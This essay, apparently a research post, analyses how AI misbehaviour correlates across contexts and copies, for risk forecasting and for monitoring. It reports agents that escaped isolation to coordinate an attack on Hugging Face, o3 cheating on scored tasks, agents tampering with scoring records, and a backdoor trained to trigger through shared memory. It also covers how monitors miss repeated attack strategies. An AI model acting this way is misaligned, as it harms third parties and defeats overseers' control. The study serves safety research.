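Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. Their clearest finding is that error-incoherence rises with the amount of reasoning. When they sorted questions by how long a model reasoned on average, errors were most random on the questions with the longest reasoning. Error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions on SWE-bench, and with reasoning length on multiple-choice safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being shut down. In one safety example, chosen because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every sample.

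Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why errors are more random after longer reasoning. To check, Hägele and colleagues split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more random. Since μ was about the same in both halves, the formula suggests that ρ was lower when the model reasoned longer.

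The results for model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models increased in size, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became less random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, randomness stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, very small models, with up to 5 million parameters, learned to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards a target. Larger models got closer to the target on average, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

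Larger models make fewer errors, which complicates comparisons of error-incoherence across model sizes because a lower μ raises (1−μ)(1−ρ) even if ρ stays the same. Suppose ρ is 0.4 for both a small model and a large one. If the small model fails half the time and the large one 10 percent of the time, error-incoherence rises from 0.30 to 0.54. Determining whether larger models fail more predictably from the context therefore also requires calculating ρ for each model.

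The comparison by reasoning length doesn't have this problem. Harder questions have a higher error rate, which by itself would lower the measure, but the measure rose.

Hägele and colleagues also averaged several o4-mini answers to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. As statistical theory predicts, the variance (the random part of the error) fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of samples averaged, and the bias (the part that depends on the question) stayed the same.

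### Objections to the measure

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM argues that the paper's term "incoherence" is misleading because it doesn't measure how often a model fails. A model with tiny errors scores as highly incoherent if those errors are mostly random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, errors became less random or stayed equally random as models grew, so the paper's emphasis on the exceptions was selective.

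A reply from the paper's team accepted that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, apologized for sloppy writing in the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He said that the measure is meant to describe the composition of the errors, not their number, and that its link with reasoning length is extremely robust. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model intelligence inconsistent.

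RobertM also objects that the paper assumes away a model that behaves well during testing in order to do harm later. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model would consistently produce an unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias. This is correct if the test includes situations in which the model does harm, since p would be near 1 in those situations and ρ would be high. If the test includes none, bias and variance are both zero, and neither error-incoherence nor ρ can reveal the problem.

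A low ρ also doesn't prove that a failure is an accident, because repeated sampling measures how consistent a behavior is, not whether it serves a goal. A commenter on RobertM's post points out that choosing at random is sometimes the best strategy, for example in games where an opponent could exploit a predictable player.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between longer and shorter reasoning on the same question. For many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. Longer reasoning would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model. This is a fair objection to conclusions about why errors become more random, but it matters less for predicting how copies behave, since ρ depends on the questions anyway.

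*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that random errors can have at least three different causes, each with its own remedy. A single number, such as ρ, is not enough to distinguish these causes.

The main limitation for estimating misbehavior is that most of the data are about wrong answers. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can reveal little about open-ended goals, because it needs a known correct answer. The finding on reasoning length suggests that ρ may be lower for long agent runs than for short replies, but o3 cheated in every run of one long task, so this isn't a general rule.

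### Which behaviors lie near each extreme

The table gives the values of ρ for misbehavior that the published figures allow, from highest to lowest.

| Study | Behavior and model | Contexts × samples | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Classifier lets a harmful prompt through | 100 × 100 | above 0.9 |
| Larsen | No full refusal; Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | 876 × 20 | 0.84 to 0.93 |
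| METR | Cheating on RE-Bench; o3 | not stated | at least 0.39, if one task made up a seventh of runs |
| Larsen | No full refusal; Qwen 3 | 876 × 20 | 0.27 to 0.61 |
| Feng and colleagues | Jailbreaks with varying prompts; two models | 159 × 10,000 | 0.06 to 0.63 |
| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | Harmful output; Llama 3.1 | 313 × 10,000 | about 0.07 |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Misaligned answers after harmless training; GPT-4o | 8 × 100 | below 0.04 |

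Behaviors fall near 1 when the context largely determines what the model does. For example, a fixed prompt either passes a filter or doesn't, most requests get a clear refusal or a clear answer, and on some tasks the scoring code makes cheating easy every time. Harmful outputs that a model rarely produces in any context fall near 0. Jailbreaks whose prompts change with each attempt fall in the middle, partly because the changes add randomness within each request.

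The mean rate explains part of this ordering. The two lowest values of ρ belong to behaviors with mean rates under 2 percent, and the models in the second row failed about 20 percent of the time. But Qwen 3 had a mean rate of 7.5 percent, close to the 10 percent of the classifier with a ρ above 0.9, while their values of ρ were much further apart.

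## Applying a measured split to a deployment

A test gives μ and ρ for a population of contexts. To forecast failures in a deployment, a company also has to know which of its copies share a context. It can then simulate the deployment:

1. List everything that more than one copy receives, such as a system prompt, a task template, tools, documents, or news of an event that could trigger the misbehavior.
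2. Put copies that share these things into groups.
3. For each group, draw a per-context rate from the distribution fitted to the test results.
4. For each group, draw the number of failures from a binomial distribution with that rate and the group's number of copies.
5. Record the total number of failures and the number in the worst group. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.

The rates in step 3 have to match the groups in step 2. If the copies in a group share a system prompt but get different user messages, the rates should come from a test that held the system prompt fixed and varied the messages.

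If the company has already tested a group's own context, it should use that estimate instead of a random draw. If there is a triggering event, the company first draws whether it happens that day, then uses the rates for days with or without the event accordingly.

### Fifty services with 200 copies each

Suppose a company runs 50 services, each with its own system prompt and 200 copies. Every copy does one task a day, and the system prompt determines the failure rate. The mean rate is 10 percent, so the company should expect 1,000 failures a day among its 10,000 copies, whatever ρ is. The standard deviations in the table come from the earlier variance formula with m = 200, and the row for ρ = 0.4 uses the beta distribution with α = 0.15 and β = 1.35:

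| ρ | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of outcomes | Chance that most copies fail in at least one service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 30 | 940 to 1,060 | almost 0 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 270 | about 520 to 1,570 | 96% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 420 | 200 to 1,800 | 99.5% |

At ρ = 0, each service has about 20 failures, with a standard deviation of 4.2, so 101 failures in one service would be 19 standard deviations above the mean. At ρ = 1, each service has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and the chance that all 50 are safe is 0.9^50, or 0.5 percent. At ρ = 0.4, each service has about a 6.3 percent chance of more than 100 failures. On average, about three of the 50 services exceed 100, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.937^50, or 96 percent.

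The 96 percent figure assumes a beta distribution. In the earlier population, where 22 percent of contexts fail 46 percent of the time and the rest never fail, ρ is also 0.4, but the chance is only about 70 percent. The two populations differ much more in the probability that at least one service has more than 120 failures, which is 89 percent under the beta distribution and almost 0 in the other population.

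The estimates from testing are also uncertain. Data set C, with 20 contexts, gave an interval for ρ of 0.04 to 0.64, which corresponds to standard deviations between 90 and 340 failures. Its mean rate has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, or 470 failures in this deployment, so uncertainty about μ would matter more than uncertainty about ρ. The company can include both uncertainties by resampling the tested contexts and refitting the distribution before each round of the simulation.

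### When services share a template

Now suppose the 50 services use only five templates, with ten services on each, and the template alone determines the failure rate. Each shared context now has 2,000 copies instead of 200. The expected number of failures is still 1,000, but the other results change:

| Contexts | Standard deviation, ρ = 0.4 | Most copies fail in some service, ρ = 0.4 | Standard deviation, ρ = 1 | Most copies fail in some service, ρ = 1 |
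|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 separate prompts | 270 | 96% | 420 | 99.5% |
| 5 templates | 850 | 33% | 1,340 | 41% |
| 1 template | 1,900 | 8% | 3,000 | 10% |

Sharing templates makes it less likely that any service will be bad, because there are fewer chances to draw a bad context. But a bad template affects ten services at once, or all 50 if there is only one template. A company with one template could easily see no serious problem in its first deployment and wrongly conclude that its copies fail independently.

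Usually a template will explain only part of the difference between services. Suppose two copies in the same service have a correlation of 0.4, and two copies in different services with the same template have a correlation of 0.2. Each copy then shares its service with 199 others and only its template with another 1,800, so the variance is

10,000 × 0.09 × [1 + 199 × 0.4 + 1,800 × 0.2]

The standard deviation is about 630, between the 270 for separate prompts and the 850 for templates that determine everything.

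To simulate this case, the company first draws an average rate t for each template from a beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 3.6. It then draws each service's rate from a beta distribution with α = 3t and β = 3(1−t), using the t of that service's template. The resulting rates have a mean of 0.1 and the two correlations above.

### Retrying and asking a second copy

If a company can detect a failure before it does harm, the simplest response is to try again. How well this works depends almost entirely on ρ. The table shows how often every attempt at a task fails, if each attempt starts fresh from the same context:

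| Attempts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 10% |

At ρ = 0.4, each retry helps less than the one before, because the tasks still failing come increasingly from bad contexts. After three failures in a row, the fourth attempt fails 70 percent of the time under the beta distribution. At that point, the company should investigate the context instead of retrying.

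Asking a second copy to check the first has the same weakness if both copies see the same context. Anthropic argues in its April 2026 risk report for Claude Mythos Preview that agents that very rarely misbehave can help supervise other agents, provided that their failures are independent. Giving the checker different instructions may reduce the correlation, but anything misleading in the first copy's documents could mislead the checker too. The only way to know whether their failures are independent is to measure how often both fail on the same tasks.

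Using a different model for the second attempt helps only if its bad contexts differ from the first model's. If two models each always fail in one context out of ten, both fail 10 percent of the time when those contexts are the same and 1 percent of the time when they are unrelated. The small models that Chang and colleagues trained separately on the same data had much the same bad contexts, so a different model may not be an independent check.

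### Repairing or blocking a context

Finding and repairing individual contexts works better when failures are concentrated in a few of them. In the example with 50 separate prompts, blocking the five or so services that fail at ρ = 1 prevents every failure. At ρ = 0.4, blocking the three or so services that fail more than half the time prevents about 440 of the 1,000 expected failures. At ρ = 0, blocking any three services prevents only 60.

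Concentrated failures are also easier to reproduce. Suppose a user reports a failure and a developer runs the same context ten more times:

| ρ | Average failures in ten new runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65% |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 91% |
| 1 | 10 | 100% |

A repair also takes fewer runs to check if the context used to fail every time, since a few clean runs show that something has changed. If the context used to fail 10 percent of the time, the developer needs 29 clean runs before the chance of seeing that many with no improvement falls below 5 percent.

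A company can use this to limit the damage from a new template. Before giving the template to 2,000 copies, it can run ten isolated copies on a test task. A template with a failure rate of 50 percent or more will almost certainly produce at least one failure in the test. At ρ = 0, the test doesn't help because every template is equally risky. The company then needs to lower the rate everywhere, for example by retraining the model, or limit the damage a single failure can do.

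### Catching a model on a later attempt

A company can also monitor its copies and intervene when it catches one misbehaving. This works better if a misbehaving model makes several attempts. Anthropic expects that if Mythos Preview ever attacked the company's systems, it would probably do so more than once. Anthropic treats the model's decisions to attack at each good opportunity as roughly independent. Under that assumption, even a model whose attack rate makes exactly one attack as likely as possible has a 63 percent chance of attacking either never or at least twice.

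This figure includes the cases with no attack, so it doesn't establish the claim. With many opportunities, the chances are about 37 percent for no attack, 37 percent for one, and 26 percent for two or more. So among the cases with at least one attack, the model attacks again only 42 percent of the time. Anthropic adds that the model is unlikely to tune its rate so exactly, and at a higher rate repeated attacks become more likely. A high ρ would also support Anthropic's argument if the same contexts recur, since a context that led to one attack would probably lead to another.

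Several attempts give a monitor several chances to catch a model only if the monitor's errors are independent. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of attempts. If its errors are independent, it misses three attempts in a row only 0.1 percent of the time. If it always misses one strategy in ten and the model repeats its strategy, it misses all three 10 percent of the time. Anthropic's monitor had blind spots of this kind. In a test by a METR staff member, an improved version of the monitor resisted 7.5 of 10 human-devised attack strategies (one apparently counted as half), but caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would not reliably find such gaps.

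### When copies can read each other's messages

All these calculations assume conditional independence, which fails if one copy's actions can change another copy's context. This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had access to about 1,300 records of agent runs when they examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

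OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they all installed software through the same internal service. An agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages on that service and asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

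It is tempting to divide 700 by 1,200 and say that the model misbehaved 58 percent of the time. But the figure changes completely with the group of agents counted:

| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched (tens of thousands) | under 4% |
| All agents that used the board (about 1,200) | about 58% |
| Agents on the board at least four hours before the attack began (533) | over 90% |

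None of these figures is a per-context rate, because the agents' decisions weren't independent samples. On the morning of July 11, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced it and posted the result. The share of agents on the board who were taking part then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. The agents' weights hadn't changed, but their contexts now included a working method and messages from others using it.

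The agents also gave each other work. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received assignments directly or indirectly from one coordinating agent. So the 700 decisions to join carry far less information than 700 separate runs would. The incident is closer to one observation than to 700 for estimating how often a group of agents starts such an attack.

Some of the dependence would have existed without any messages. The agents had similar instructions, and the developers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues say impossible tasks give agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. The instructions and tasks are an ordinary shared context, and a tester could measure their effect by running isolated agents on the same tasks. A tester can't separate this effect from the effect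 of the messages using data from the incident, and OpenAI has withdrawn the internal model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved.

Communication between agents can raise the mean rate of misbehavior as well as the correlation. Suppose each of 1,000 isolated agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding and using a forbidden method, so that one agent does so on average. Now suppose the first agent to find it posts it where all the others can read it, and 90 percent of them copy it. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one agent finds the method, in which case about 900 agents use it. The average therefore rises from 1 agent to about 570. A test of isolated agents would correctly measure their rate as 0.1 percent, but the average rate in this deployment would be about 57 percent.

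When agents can communicate, a tester should treat the whole group as one sample, run it many times from a fresh start, and count how many runs include misbehavior and how many agents take part. These runs take a lot of compute, but adding agents to one group doesn't replace them. A partial test that takes less compute is to put a message describing the forbidden method into an isolated agent's context and measure how often the agent copies the method.

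### Misbehavior that spreads during deployment

Misbehavior could also spread in ways other than messages on a shared board. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model can start out with largely harmless aims and develop dangerous ones after release. A rare context might lead one copy to adopt a harmful goal, and that copy could then influence others through shared code, internet posts, memory files or altered system prompts. In the most extreme case, it could tamper with the servers that run the model.

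In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok for a time called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. Redwood Research treats this as an example of an odd trait spreading through text on the internet. It thinks a deliberately pursued harmful goal is quite unlikely to spread among current models, but that in the near future this is more plausible than a model hiding such a goal throughout training and testing.

Testing before release can miss the risk that misbehavior spreads from one copy to others. Tests of isolated copies estimate how many will start misbehaving on their own, but they don't measure R, the average number of other copies that each misbehaving copy causes to misbehave. If R is below 1, each original case produces an average of 1/(1−R) cases, counting itself, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, a single case can spread to a large part of the deployment.

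Anthropic considers this risk in its Mythos Preview report and gives reasons to think spread would be limited. Copies inside the company would have to communicate mostly through text such as code and internal messages, which employees or automated monitors can read. If a large piece of harmful information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, at least one person would probably see it. The first attempts would also probably either fail to spread or cause misbehavior that is easy to notice.

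Anthropic acknowledges that agents could communicate with less monitoring on the open internet. It rates this risk as low for Mythos Preview, partly because few outsiders had access to the model and because it did not usually seem careful enough to plan around the company's safeguards.

Redwood Research largely agrees with this assessment, but objects that the report's overall conclusions don't account for the spread of goals. It also expects that the argument from limited ability will soon fail, as models get better at planning and at breaking into systems. A clean record with earlier models would then be weak evidence, because a more capable model might try to spread its goals only when it had a good chance of success.

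The July incident gives some support to both sides. Agents shared a forbidden method with hundreds of others through a channel OpenAI had not meant them to have, which weakens any argument that relies on knowing all the channels. But the agents were trying to get credit for their assigned tasks, so the incident doesn't show that a lasting harmful goal can spread the same way. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, but that rating covers much more than spread between copies.

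Testing can miss a behavior that depends on shared memory. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked in several contexts with the same memory file. The company's pre-deployment audit missed the behavior, although its monitoring during deployment can detect it. A tester who started every sample with an empty memory file would measure a rate of zero in every context. When deployed copies keep or share memory, the test needs some contexts with memory files already used in many sessions.

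### What to report

A company can make these forecasts only if the tester publishes more than a mean rate. Data set C shows how little space the rest takes:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population of contexts | Requests drawn at random from one month of a support service's logs, in proportion to use; exact text held fixed |
| Contexts, n | 20 |
| Samples per context, k | 10, each in a fresh session at the deployment's temperature |
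| Mean rate, μ | 10%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points |
| Intraclass correlation, ρ | 0.42, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Distribution of per-context rates | 14 contexts with no failures, two with one, and one each with two, three, five and eight |
| Judge's error | On 60 responses relabeled by a person, the judge wrongly marked 1 of 52 good ones and missed 1 of 8 failures |

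The counts in the sixth row are the most useful because anyone who has them can recalculate μ and ρ, fit a different distribution, or check whether one or two contexts produced most of the failures. For a large test, a table of how many contexts had each number of failures is enough. If the contexts are variations on a smaller set of scenarios, the tester should also give the counts for each scenario. For agents, the tester should also state whether the copies could communicate or share memory.

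Estimating the judge's error requires a clear definition of misbehavior, because changing the definition can affect the measured rate more than sampling error does. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the agents' records for an interest in tampering with those records. With narrow criteria, it found such interest in at least 20 percent of agents. Earlier estimates were around 50 percent, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. A judge that does this could label the same kind of misbehavior as acceptable in every sample.
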